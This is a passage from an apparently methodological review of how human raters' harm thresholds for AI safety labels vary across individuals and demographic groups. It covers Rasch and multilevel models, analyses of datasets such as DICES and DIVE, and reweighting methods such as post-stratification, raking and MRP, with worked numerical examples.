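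Li and colleagues built the collection to study disagreement, not to plot psychometric curves. It includes at most two versions of any original prompt, so it can't show where people stop accepting one particular kind of request. Disagreement was greatest at the middle and upper-middle levels, and the target for each end of the range was only 1% of the prompts, or one or two items, which is too few to estimate the top and bottom of a curve. People also rated requests, not replies. A harmful request can get a harmless refusal, so a threshold for requests doesn't carry over to what a chatbot may say.

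A developer who wants a curve should write a full series for each important subject, perhaps ten versions of one reply. People who won't take part in the main study can compare the versions in pairs and say which is worse. If they disagree about the order, the series doesn't measure a single kind of severity. If they largely agree, the developer can give the series to each group of raters, mixed with other items so that the progression isn't obvious, and find the version that half of each group flags.

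A group's curve needs more careful reading than an individual's. If half the members start to object at version 3 and the rest at version 7, the group's 50% point lies between the two, where no member's threshold is. The curve will also rise slowly, which looks like inconsistency even if every member is perfectly consistent. Repeated ratings from the same people can show whether the slow rise comes from inconsistent individuals or from individuals with different thresholds.

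### Estimating each rater's severity

Many projects give raters different batches of items, which makes raw flag rates hard to compare. The *Rasch model*, which researchers first used for educational tests, deals with this by giving every item a harmfulness and every rater a severity. In its simplest form,

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(harmfulness + severity))).

Rater severity here means a person's general tendency to flag items. Suppose a mild item has a harmfulness of −1 and a bad one has a harmfulness of 1, while a lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a strict rater 1.

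| | Mild item | Bad item |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 12% | 50% |
| Strict rater | 50% | 88% |

If the strict rater gets only mild items and the lenient rater gets only bad ones, both will flag half of their items even though their thresholds are far apart. The model can recover the difference in thresholds if the two batches share some items or if other raters' batches connect them. Without these links, it can't separate differences between raters from differences between items.

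Unlike signal detection, the Rasch model needs no answer key, because it estimates the harmfulness of the items from the ratings. But it measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If everyone in the pool became one unit more lenient, the model would fit the new ratings equally well by estimating every item to be one unit less harmful. It can therefore identify a lenient rater in a mixed pool, but not a pool that is lenient as a whole. To detect a lenient pool, a developer needs some of the same items to be rated by another sample that is closer to the target population.

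The model also assumes that everyone ranks the items in the same order and that all raters discriminate equally well, so a careless person who flags half of everything at random gets an unremarkable severity estimate. More flexible versions estimate how sharply each rater discriminates, but they usually keep the single order. People who disagree about whether mockery of religion is worse than a sexual joke can't share one scale. A developer can fit separate models for different kinds of harm, or check whether a group's answers on certain items differ from what its overall severity predicts.

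### Whether a higher score means more harm

Raters also differ in how they use a rating scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, one person may give a 4 to anything unpleasant while another saves it for the worst item they see that day. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) propose two measures meant to separate such habits from a rater's response to severity. They object that models like Rasch's put everyone on a common scale, so real differences in outlook are treated as statistical error. Their measures allow each rater a different view of severity and compare that view with a chosen reference that labels every item safe or unsafe.

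One of the measures, *weighted recall area*, shows how well a rater separates unsafe items from safe ones. It adds up, over every score *k*,

P(score below *k*, given a safe item) × P(score of *k*, given an unsafe item).

The total is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties add nothing to the total, so a rater who gives nearly everything a 2 gets a low one.

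The other, *monotonic precision area*, shows whether each step up the scale means something. For every score, the researchers find the share of items with that score that the reference calls unsafe. They then add up how far each share rises above the highest shares at lower scores, and divide by the largest possible total. Suppose two groups produce these results:

| Score | Unsafe share, group with steady steps | Unsafe share, group with a flat middle |
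|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| Monotonic precision area | 0.60 | 0.47 |

In the group with the flat middle, a 3 is no more likely than a 1 to mean that an item is unsafe. A developer who treated that group's 3s as more serious than its 1s would be relying on either noise or a view of severity that differs from the reference.

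Mishra and colleagues tested the measures on simulated raters. When the raters shifted many of their scores downward, the separation measure fell sharply, but the measure of steps barely changed because the items stayed in mostly the same order. When raters gave 0 to everything except the severe items and scored those at random, the reverse happened. Standard statistics such as rank correlation did not detect the randomness.

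Still, the measures don't completely remove the effect of scale habits. A rater who uses only 0 and 4 but agrees with the reference on every item gets a perfect 1 for separation and, by the researchers' published code, only 0.17 for steps. So a low value for steps can come from someone who treats the scale as a yes-or-no question. Mishra and colleagues recommend encouraging raters to use the whole scale and looking at the distribution of a group's scores before drawing conclusions.

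They applied both measures to DIVE's ratings of AI-generated images. With safety experts as the reference, Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest values for steps, but they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as everyone else. On sexual images, for instance, Latinx raters had values of 0.34 for steps and 0.62 for separation, compared with 0.45 and 0.64 for White raters. With the other raters as the reference, Black raters had the lowest values on both measures.

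Which group appears least responsive to harm depends on the standard. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines cover harms to historically marginalized groups that a crowd's collective judgment can miss. The experts also disagreed with one another; on average, about four out of five gave an image the same label.

Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups, though they recommend choosing the most responsive raters within every group when a developer is training a model to follow guidelines. That makes sense for guidelines but would be a mistake for a population-level limit. Among Black raters, for example, it would keep those whose judgments were closest to the experts' and drop those who saw something the experts did not. The pool would still have the right demographic shares, but it would lose some of the disagreement the developer recruited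 it to capture.

### Harmful to the rater or to other people

The way a developer phrases the question can also make two groups' thresholds seem different or similar. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analyzed ratings from 637 people, who scored each of about fifty images from 0 to 4 on how harmful they found it and on how harmful they thought others would find it.

| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others | Difference |
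|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than its own members did. The wording also changed the apparent gaps between groups. Black raters scored the images 0.39 points higher than White raters when they answered for themselves, but only 0.19 points higher when they answered for others. The gap between women and men shrank from 0.21 to 0.08. A developer who asked only about others could conclude that gender hardly matters.

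Wang and colleagues tested whether women and non-White raters gave higher scores for themselves because the images more often showed people like them. They removed 350 sexual or gender-related images and repeated the comparison between women and men, then removed 200 images about race or nationality and repeated the comparison between White and non-White raters. The results barely changed, so something else must explain most of the pattern.

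Raters had to predict how others would react, and they may have predicted badly. They expected others to rate the images about 1.2 on average, but their answers about themselves averaged about 0.9. However, "others" is vague, and some raters may have pictured children or trauma survivors, who were not in the pool. A developer who wants to know what a population tolerates should ask people about their own reactions. If the developer also wants to protect a particular group, the question should name that group.

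The raters' written comments show that a harm rating can reflect things other than harm. Some people found distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions didn't mention image quality. Others objected to the prompt even when the picture was innocent. When the prompt was "Red paint over man sleeping", many raters chose "violent" as the reason for their rating, and some commented that people who hadn't read the prompt would mistake the paint for blood. These raters might have had an ordinary threshold for violence and given a clearer picture a much lower score. Only about one rating in six came with a comment, so the comments can't show how often this happens, but they are still an easy way to find items that raters misread.

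### When harmful items become rare

People's thresholds also depend on what they have just seen. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6% partway through. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about the effect and paid them to stay consistent.

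The same thing happened with judgments much closer to harm ratings. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected proposals they would have accepted before.

A rater who only wanted to minimize mistakes would flag less readily as harm became rarer. By the formula Bakalar and colleagues use, a rater with a d′ of 1.5 who thinks missed harm and wrong flags are equally bad should have a criterion of 0 when half the items are harmful and about 1.8 when 6% are. The participants instead flagged more readily as harm became rarer, apparently because they judged each item against the recent ones.

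The effect may not be equally strong when people rate AI output, but developers have good reason to look for it. Red teams elicit far more harmful output than ordinary users see. Raters who spend a day on it may accept replies they would have flagged in a batch of normal conversations, so a threshold measured on that material could be too lenient for everyday use. Two groups could also appear to differ in tolerance only because one rated a more harmful batch.

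To compare groups of raters fairly, a developer should give them all the same mix of items, in random order. To find out how the rarity of harmful material affects the threshold, the developer can give some raters a batch with about as much of it as ordinary use produces and others a batch with far more, including the same borderline items in both. If raters flag the borderline items more often in the first batch, the developer should set the limit from that batch, because it is closer to what users will see.

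## Testing whether groups draw the line in different places

The obvious way to test whether groups have different harm thresholds is to compare how often they flag conversations as unsafe. In the US-only part of DICES, Asian raters did so 39.1% of the time and White raters 28.7%. Everyone rated the same 350 conversations, so the gap can't come from one group seeing worse material. But the pool had only 21 Asian raters and 25 White raters, so a handful of unusually strict people could account for most of the gap.

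The number of ratings makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The two groups gave 16,100 ratings, but each person gave 350 of them, so the ratings aren't independent. If they were, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of a chance error) would be about 0.75 points, and a gap fourteen times that size would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If individual flag rates within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about six points, and the gap is less than twice that.

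### How a multilevel model separates people from groups

A multilevel model deals with this problem by splitting each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + group effect + error.

The item effect is how much more harmful raters in general find this item than the average item. The group effect is the tendency of a group's members to rate items as more or less harmful, and the rater effect is how far one person departs from that tendency. The error is everything else, such as slips and one person's unusual reaction to one item. For yes-or-no ratings, the sum determines the probability of a flag, which makes this a Rasch model with an extra term for groups.

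*DisaBench* (2026), a test for disability-related harms in language models, found that individual raters differed in strictness (a rater effect) even though they almost entirely agreed on which categories of harm were worse. The four raters' median harm scores for the prompts ranged from 2 to 4, but their rankings of the categories had a rank correlation of 0.99. If the two strictest raters had been women and the two most lenient had been men, a comparison of averages would have suggested a large gender gap. A multilevel model would have given that gap a very wide margin of error, because two people per group are too few to separate the effect of gender from individual temperament.

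The model compares the gap between groups with the spread among people in the same group. Simpler methods don't do this properly. Homan and colleagues explain that ordinary regression assumes ratings are independent, and that analysis of variance can't handle overlapping dependencies. Ratings have overlapping dependencies because each one belongs to both a rater and a conversation.

Many multilevel models also pull the estimates for small groups toward the overall average. If each person rates many items, the share of a group's raw difference that survives is roughly

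*n* / (*n* + *r*),

where *n* is the number of raters in the group and *r* is the variance among raters within groups divided by the variance between groups. If *r* is 20, a group of ten keeps a third of its raw difference and a group of 100 keeps 83%. This makes a developer less likely to conclude that a small group is remarkably strict because of three people. It can also hide a real difference in a group from which the developer recruited too few.

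To test whether groups differ, researchers fit the model with and without the group term. They check whether the term improves the fit by more than chance would and how much it reduces the variance among raters. If that variance falls by 5%, group membership accounts for about 5% of the stable differences between raters.

### Two analyses of DICES

Homan and colleagues fitted models of this kind to all of DICES, which covers 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India. Their Bayesian models attach a probability to each conclusion. They estimated an 89% chance that men's and women's ratings differ at all, but only a 38% chance that the difference is large. Race had no clear effect on its own once they held the other traits constant, but some combinations of traits did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find a problem, and East Asian women were 53.5%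 less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe.

The published findings on age contradict each other. The results section reports 35% fewer "safe" ratings with each older generation, but the discussion concludes that younger raters were stricter.

The largest differences were between phases of the project. South Asian raters had an estimated 63% chance of calling a conversation safe in the first phase and 11% in the third. White raters changed much less: their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 7% to 13%. The third phase contained more conversations that experts considered unsafe, so Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of color may react more strongly to severe content. But the researchers recruited raters in both India and the United States for the first two phases and only in the United States for the third, and their models did not include country as a variable.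 The change among South Asian raters may therefore partly reflect a difference between people living in India and Americans of South Asian descent.

Homan and colleagues also fitted models that used experts' severity labels directly. In these, the pattern was clear only for Indigenous raters. Their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose 33 points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 points for White raters. The pool had only ten Indigenous raters, so a larger sample should confirm this result before a developer relies on it.

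In the main model without interactions, the predictors explained about 28% of the variation in ratings. They included the project phase as well as race, gender, age and education, so treating the 28% as the share explained by demographics could overstate their role.

The ten-point gap between Asian and White raters comes from a 2025 Rasch-type reanalysis that used only the 350 conversations everyone in the US pool had rated. Raters of all other races, taken together, fell in between at 33.9%. The gap between Asian and White raters was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but differences by age and gender were not (p-values between 0.67 and 0.85).

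The racial result is weaker than it looks. The analysts merged Black, Latino and multiracial raters into one group of 58, so their figures can't show whether Black raters were stricter, as they were on the lynching-tree conversation. They also grouped East and South Asian raters together, although Homan and colleagues found opposite patterns among women in those two groups. A p-value of 0.025 wouldn't be significant after correcting for even three comparisons, and the analysts made more than three.

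The model also let the racial gap vary by topic. In such a model, the main estimate normally describes only the baseline topic, here gender and sexuality. The estimated gap between White and Asian raters was about a third as large for health conversations as for that baseline, though the difference between topics was uncertain (p = 0.076). DICES therefore gives good reason to think background affects some ratings, but it doesn't support ranking racial groups by strictness.

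### Raters' traits in PLURIHARMS

Race, age and gender may be poor summaries of a person. For PLURIHARMS, Li and colleagues collected ten demographic details from each of their 100 raters and asked them 58 questions about their values, moral judgments, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. The researchers reduced the answers to three broad factors, then used the lasso, a statistical method that drops predictors that add too little.

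The selected traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. The content of the prompts explained 27%, far more than any trait the researchers measured.

Raters who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings. Raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. The lasso didn't select race, religion, income or sexual orientation as general predictors. However, the weight raters gave to harm to children varied slightly with race, sexual orientation and political affiliation.

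Exposure to abuse may not always make people stricter. Homan and colleagues describe a study by Kumar and colleagues of 17,280 raters, in which people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to call posts toxic. Witnessing abuse differs from experiencing it, so this result and the finding that experiencing abuse makes people stricter may both be right. A developer who wants to use exposure to abuse to predict ratings should ask raters separately whether they have been targeted and whether they have seen others targeted.

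Race may still make a difference even though it wasn't among the predictors, because 100 people are a small sample for comparing several racial groups. The traits that were among the predictors also deserve some doubt. The model that tested them had a separate effect for each prompt but none for each rater, so it treated one person's 150 ratings much like ratings from 150 different people with the same traits. This makes chance patterns look significant.

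The 2.3% is also a share of *all* the variation in the ratings, including differences between mild and severe prompts, which no rater trait could explain. If stable differences between raters made up a fifth of the total, the same traits would explain 11.5% of those differences. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if they are shares of the same kind of variation.

### Cultural zones in eight datasets

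Saakyan and colleagues measured the share of variance among raters, which is closer to what a developer needs to know about thresholds. They fitted multilevel models to the eight datasets that reported both demographics and geography. These included DICES-990 (the larger part of DICES), the others already described, and three less familiar datasets. CulturalFrames contains ratings of stereotypes in AI-generated images. For CREHate, people of five nationalities rated toxic text, and for Severity, people in eight countries rated how serious various kinds of harmful content are.

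The table shows how much the variance among raters fell when the researchers added demographics to a basic model, and how much further it fell when they added each rater's cultural zone.

| Dataset | Fall from demographics | Further fall from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 8.9% | none |
| CulturalFrames | 4.4% (not significant) | 18.5% |
| PRISM | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 6.5% |
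| NLPositionality | 10.5% (not significant) | 2.1% (not significant) |
| D3 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| CREHate | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Severity | 1.6% | 3.2% |

Cultural zone alone reduced the variance by 5.1% on average, and by 4.6% when the model already included demographics. CulturalFrames raises both averages, and without it the 4.6% falls to 2.7%. Its raters judged only images made for their own culture, so a zone that happened to get more stereotyped images could look stricter than it was. The model can't fully separate stricter raters from more stereotyped images because no image was rated in more than one zone.

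Some of the other figures are also hard to interpret. DICES-990 drew its raters from only two countries, the United States and India, so its zone effect reflects any difference between the two groups, including how the project recruited them. All DIVE raters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and ethnicity may already have captured much of what country of birth could add. D3 did not report ethnicity, which may explain why demographics accounted for so little.

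Even so, cultural zone improved predictions beyond demographics in six datasets covering quite different tasks, which is better evidence of a general effect of culture than any one dataset could provide. The effect is small on average. D3 was the only dataset in which the researchers found that culture changed how age or gender related to ratings. It was also the largest, and the only one with balanced ages and genders within each region, so the researchers may have been unable to detect such a pattern in the others.

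### Items that only one part of the world flags

A developer can't tell from an average effect which items would get the wrong label. Saakyan and colleagues tried to find those items by searching for culturally sensitive ones. Their calculation explains why their estimate fell from about 10% of items to about 3% under a stricter cutoff.

For each quarter of the cultural map, the researchers estimated the probability that most people there would flag the item. They began by treating every possible flag rate as equally likely, then updated that assumption with the ratings. With only three ratings, the results are:

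| Raters who flagged the item | Probability that most people in that quarter would |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 6% |
| 1 of 3 | 31% |
| 2 of 3 | 69% |
| 3 of 3 | 94% |

They then multiplied the probability that most people in one quarter would flag the item by the probability that most people in each other quarter would *not*. An item counted as culturally sensitive if the result was above 0.5. Suppose two of three raters in one quarter flagged an item and none of three in another did. The result is 0.69 × 0.94, or about 0.64, so the item qualifies, though it would fail the stricter cutoff of 0.7. If one of the two raters who flagged it had answered differently, the result would have been 0.29, and the item would not have qualified under either cutoff.

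With so few ratings, chance alone can make items look culturally sensitive. If everyone in both quarters had a 50% chance of flagging an item, two panels of three would make it look sensitive about 22% of the time. Most items in these datasets had more raters, and most don't divide people evenly, so 22% is not an estimate of the error in the published figures. But a developer who repeats the calculation should also assign the raters to quarters at random and count how many items still qualify, because only the excess over that number is evidence of cultural differences.

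Some examples are hard to explain by chance. One post in CREHate congratulated Uganda on "fighting back" against homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters from secular countries that emphasize self-expression found it harmful, but only one of five from secular countries that emphasize survival did. Those two results alone give a score of 0.86 under the researchers' formula.

In D3, raters from traditional countries that emphasize survival were the only ones to flag 289 of the 485 sensitive items. The same was true of 85 of 123 in DIVE and 107 of 130 in DICES-990, where India was the only country in that group. A pool without these raters would have missed far more sensitive items than one without, say, raters from traditional countries that emphasize self-expression. But the first group isn't stricter on every subject, since the raters who objected to the post about Uganda were from secular countries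 that emphasize self-expression.

### How 5% of the variance can change a label

Group membership can explain little of the variation in thresholds and still change which items count as harmful. For example, suppose a population has two groups of equal size whose thresholds follow bell curves of the same width, and group membership explains 5% of the total variance in thresholds.

If the total variance is 1, the groups' averages lie √0.05, or about 0.22, on either side of the overall average. The standard deviation within each group is √0.95, or about 0.97. Now take an item exactly as severe as the population's median threshold, so that half the population flags it. The share of the stricter group that flags it is

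Φ(0.22 / 0.97) ≈ 59%,

where Φ converts a distance from the middle of a bell curve into the share of the curve below that point. In the more lenient group, the share is 41%. A majority of one group would block the item and a majority of the other would allow it.

| Whole population | Stricter group | More lenient group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% flag it | 59% | 41% |
| 60% | 69% | 51% |
| 75% | 82% | 68% |
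| 90% | 94% | 86% |
| 99% | more than 99% | 98% |

The two groups' majority labels differ only for items that between about 41% and 59% of the whole population would flag, so clear cases are barely affected. Safety testing can still include many items in that range, because raters often split almost evenly. If the limit were 20% instead of a majority, 26% of the stricter group would flag an item exactly at the limit, compared with only 14% of the more lenient group.

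A pool drawn mostly from one group can also give a different answer. If 80% of its members belonged to the stricter group, about 55% of the pool would flag the median item. A very large pool with that makeup would reliably label the item "harmful", even though the population is evenly divided on it. With 25 raters, chance would often matter more than the pool's makeup. Even a panel of that size drawn only from the stricter group would fail to flag the item nearly one time in five.

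A similar effect appears when people rank AI models. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare pairs of models in conversation. They fitted a multilevel statistical model with terms for age, ethnicity and politics. Among the 28 AI models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight difference in preference could move one of them several places.

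That study measured which model people preferred, not what they would tolerate. Participants also compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, but 65% of those comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when they picked an overall winner. Ordinary conversations probably gave them little reason to prefer one model's safety to another's. That age mattered in this study therefore doesn't show that it is the best trait for predicting harm thresholds, and in DIVE it was the weakest of the three traits.

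### Groups that differ on only some subjects

The worked example assumes that one group is a little stricter about everything. Real groups may be stricter on some subjects and more lenient on others. If a group flags racist jokes ten percentage points more often than other people and sexual jokes ten percentage points less often, an analysis with a single group effect could find no difference.

Rastogi and colleagues looked for such differences in DIVE by simulating small panels. For each image, they drew five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else, then checked whether the two averages fell on opposite sides of a cutoff. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images for which, in at least half the draws, the group's panel would have objected and the other panel would not.

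Of the 450 bias-related images, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that other raters passed. Panels of White raters tended to miss 17 that non-White raters flagged. Women flagged 9 to 14 images of each kind (biased, sexual and violent) that men passed. Age made no large difference for sexual or violent images.

Repeating the draw 100 times makes these estimates look more precise than they are. Each image had about 32 ratings, or roughly six per ethnic group, so a group's simulated panels of five for that image were all drawn from the same six or so people. Repeating the draw can't show how six other members of the group would have rated the image. The totals are more reliable than the verdict on any one image, because chance errors partly cancel out across hundreds of images.

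Rastogi and colleagues also measured whether people agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. They divided agreement within a group by agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means the group has a distinct view. Generation Z as a whole scored only 1.04, but Black members of Generation Z scored 1.39 and Black millennials scored 1.30. Only these two combinations of traits remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. An analyst who looked at age alone would have missed how distinct these groups were.

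Other evidence supports this. In STAR, the gap between in-group and out-group raters was clearer for hate speech than for stereotypes. In DisaBench, each rater gave the highest scores to the kinds of harm closest to their own experience of disability. A rater's relation to the material may therefore matter more than their group's general tendencies.

A developer can test whether differences between groups depend on the topic by adding an interaction between group and topic to the statistical model. Estimating that interaction takes far more data than estimating a single group effect, and checking many combinations makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. The developer should therefore choose the few combinations that matter, such as Black raters and racist content, before looking at the ratings, and treat any other pattern as tentative until it is confirmed with new raters.

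### The case against demographics

Other researchers doubt that demographics are worth modeling at all. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could learn to predict individual people's ratings. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States, who had rated how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or whether the conversations in the US-only part of DICES were safe.

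Researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 with different information about each rater. One version received only the text being rated. Another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and another received the text and the rater's ID number. When the models predicted how raters from the training data would judge new texts, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made almost no difference.

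The researchers then tested the models on people whose ratings were not in the training data. If the models had learned how demographic groups rate, the demographic details should still have helped, but they gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gains had come mainly from raters with a unique combination of traits, such as the only Black man with a graduate degree in his early thirties. Their profiles identified them individually, as an ID number would. Profiles that many raters shared gave no consistent improvement.

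This is strong evidence against using demographics to predict how a particular person would rate something, but much weaker evidence that groups have the same thresholds. A test of individual predictions could easily miss a difference that matters to a panel's verdict. In the worked example, 5% of the variance was enough to reverse some majority labels. Yet knowing a person's group would improve a guess about their rating only for items in the narrow band around the median, and there it would raise accuracy from 50% to 59% at most. If 90% of the population flags an item, the best guess for a member of either group is "flag". The safety portion of the test was also small, with only 25 unfamiliar raters.

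Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while raters' ID numbers made them worse. The conflicting results may come from differences in the datasets or in how each team built its models. Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied sexism and found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics. Saakyan and colleagues likewise accept that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety judgments better than broad demographic categories.

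The argument for using demographics is practical. Age, gender and ethnicity take a few seconds to report, while the questionnaires in PLURIHARMS had 58 items. Even with those questionnaires, personality, values and demographics together left most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Individual rating habits predict better, but a developer can learn them only by having each person rate many items, and they provide no information about people outside the pool.

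Demographics can also help check a rater pool even if they don't cause differences in tolerance. Suppose older people flag more crude jokes only because more of them dislike swearing. A pool with too few older people would still be too lenient on crude jokes. Recruiting more of them would help, unless older people who do paid tasks online were more tolerant of swearing than others their age.

For that reason, a developer should add a few attitude questions to the usual demographic ones. It is best to use questions from a large national survey, such as how much offensive speech people should have to put up with, so that the developer can compare the pool's answers with the public's. Every rater should also judge the same short set of items, which directly measures how severe each rater is and adds little work. If the pool is too young or too tolerant, the developer will know which raters'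 judgments should count for more.

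## Reweighting a skewed pool to match the population

Survey researchers give each person a weight so that some people's answers count for more. A developer can do the same with ratings it already has, which is much cheaper than recruiting again. But weights correct a skewed pool only under certain conditions, and they usually make the result less precise.

Suppose a pool of 100 raters contains 75 people of type A and 25 of type B, while the target population is half A and half B. A type A rater has a 30% chance of flagging a certain item, and a type B rater has a 60% chance. The pool's expected flag rate is

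0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 60% = 37.5%,

but the population's rate is 45%. If the developer blocks anything that at least 40% of people would flag, the pool's ratings let the item through even though the population would want it blocked.

### One weight for each group

The simplest correction is *post-stratification*. The developer needs to know which stratum each rater belongs to and what share of the population each stratum makes up. Every rater in a stratum gets the weight

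population share / pool share,

which is 0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67 for type A and 0.50 / 0.25 = 2 for type B. The developer then adds up the weights of the raters who flagged the item and divides by the sum of all the weights. The 75 type A raters now count as 50 people and so do the 25 type B raters, which gives 45%.

The size of the correction depends on how skewed the pool is and how much the groups' flag rates differ. Type B's share is 25 points too low and the flag rates are 30 points apart, so the correction is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points. If the groups had the same flag rate, reweighting would not change the overall rate.

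Weighting has a cost, because the estimate now depends heavily on 25 people. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's free weighting software, measure this cost with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example this is 100² / (75 × 0.67² + 25 × 2²) = 75. The margin of error grows from about 9.5 points to 11, so the range around the corrected estimate is 34% to 56%. The best guess has moved across the 40% limit, but the ratings are still compatible with either decision.

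### When the developer knows only the totals

Post-stratifying on several traits requires knowing the population share of every combination of those traits, such as women over 60 with a degree. Marbach (2026) explains in *Bounding MrP* that census offices often withhold such detailed tables for small areas to protect privacy. They also rarely ask about the traits that best predict opinions, such as party loyalty.

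*Raking* needs only the total for each trait. Suppose the developer also wants to correct for age, and knows that half the population is under 40. The pool looks like this:

| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 50 raters, 30% flag | 25 raters, 30% flag |
| Type B | 5 raters, none flag | 20 raters, 75% flag |

The developer first applies the weights for type, 0.67 and 2. Younger raters then make up 43% of the weighted pool, so the developer multiplies their weights by 1.15 and the older raters' weights by 0.88. That corrects age but raises type A's share to 53%. The developer keeps correcting type and then age until both match the population. The final flag rate is about 43%.

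Raking assumes that type and age are related in the population as they are in the pool. In this pool, type A raters tend to be young and type B raters tend to be older. Raking preserves that pattern, so younger type B people end up as 13% of the weighted pool. If they are 25% of the population, as they would be if type and age were unrelated, the flag rate is 34% and the item passes.

Marbach proposes calculating the lowest and highest estimates consistent with the known totals. In the example they are 15% and 52.5%, so the totals alone aren't enough to make the decision. The range is sometimes much narrower. In Marbach's analysis of Swiss referendums, it was narrow enough to distinguish areas with higher support for a proposal from areas with lower support.

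Even with a complete population table, the 34% estimate would rely on five younger type B raters. None of them flagged the item, but as many as 45% of such people might. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) deals with small strata. The developer first fits a multilevel model that estimates the flag rate for every combination of traits and pulls the estimates for small groups toward values predicted from the rest of the data. The developer then averages those estimates, weighting each combination by its share of the population.

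Suppose the model starts from type B's overall rate of 60%. It might then move a fifth of the way toward the observed rate of the five younger raters, and half of the way toward that of the 20 older ones. The two groups' estimated rates become 48% and 67.5%, and the population estimate is 44%.

| Method | Population information used | Estimated flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | none | 37.5% |
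| Post-stratification on type | total for type | 45% |
| Raking | totals for type and age | 43% |
| Post-stratification on combinations | all four combinations | 34% |
| MRP | all four combinations | 44% |

The last two methods use the same population table, but their estimates differ by ten points because MRP treats the agreement among all five younger type B raters as mostly chance. Only ratings from more people in that group could show whether that is right.

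With real data, the methods often agree better than this. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, reanalyzed a survey of 4,364 married women recruited through Twitter, 46% of whom had kept their surnames. MRP estimated the US rate at 29% and raking at 26%, so which method they used mattered far less than whether they corrected the sample at all. Raking gave some women weights above 30, and its estimate was noisier. But MRP matched the population only on education and decade of marriage separately, not on the combination of the two, a fault its users could easily have overlooked.

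Petrova and colleagues used MRP to adjust their ranking of AI models to census data. Their statistical model adds up a separate effect for each trait, so it needs only each trait's population totals. But it can't represent a group with a combination of traits whose members differ from what those traits predict separately, as Black members of Generation Z did in DIVE.

### Copying labels from under-represented raters

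All these methods assume that people from each group rated the item. With three raters per item and a pool that is one-quarter type B, about 42% of items would have no type B rater. A developer can't reweight those items one by one, but it can reweight the whole collection of labels before training a model on it.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this by copying labels, a method called Population-Aligned Instance Replication. The developer calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by the same constant, and rounds each result to a whole number, which is how many times the label appears in the training data. In the running example, multiplying 0.67 and 2 by 1.5 gives 1 and 3, so each type B label would appear three times. The choice of constant matters, because scaled weights of 0.8 and 1.4 would both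 round to 1 and leave the skew in place.

To test the method, Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 tweets. Fifteen people had labeled each one for offensive language and for hate speech, and the researchers drew 12 of the 15 labels at random. They then invented a population that was half type A and half type B. If 50% of the real labels called a tweet offensive, a simulated type A rater might have a 40% chance of doing so and a type B rater a 60% chance. The researchers varied this shift from 5 to 30 points in each direction, without letting any probability fall below zero or rise above 100%. They made four sets of training labels:

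| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on 2,000 of the tweets, tuned it on 500 and tested it on the other 500. They repeated the training five times for each set and averaged the results.

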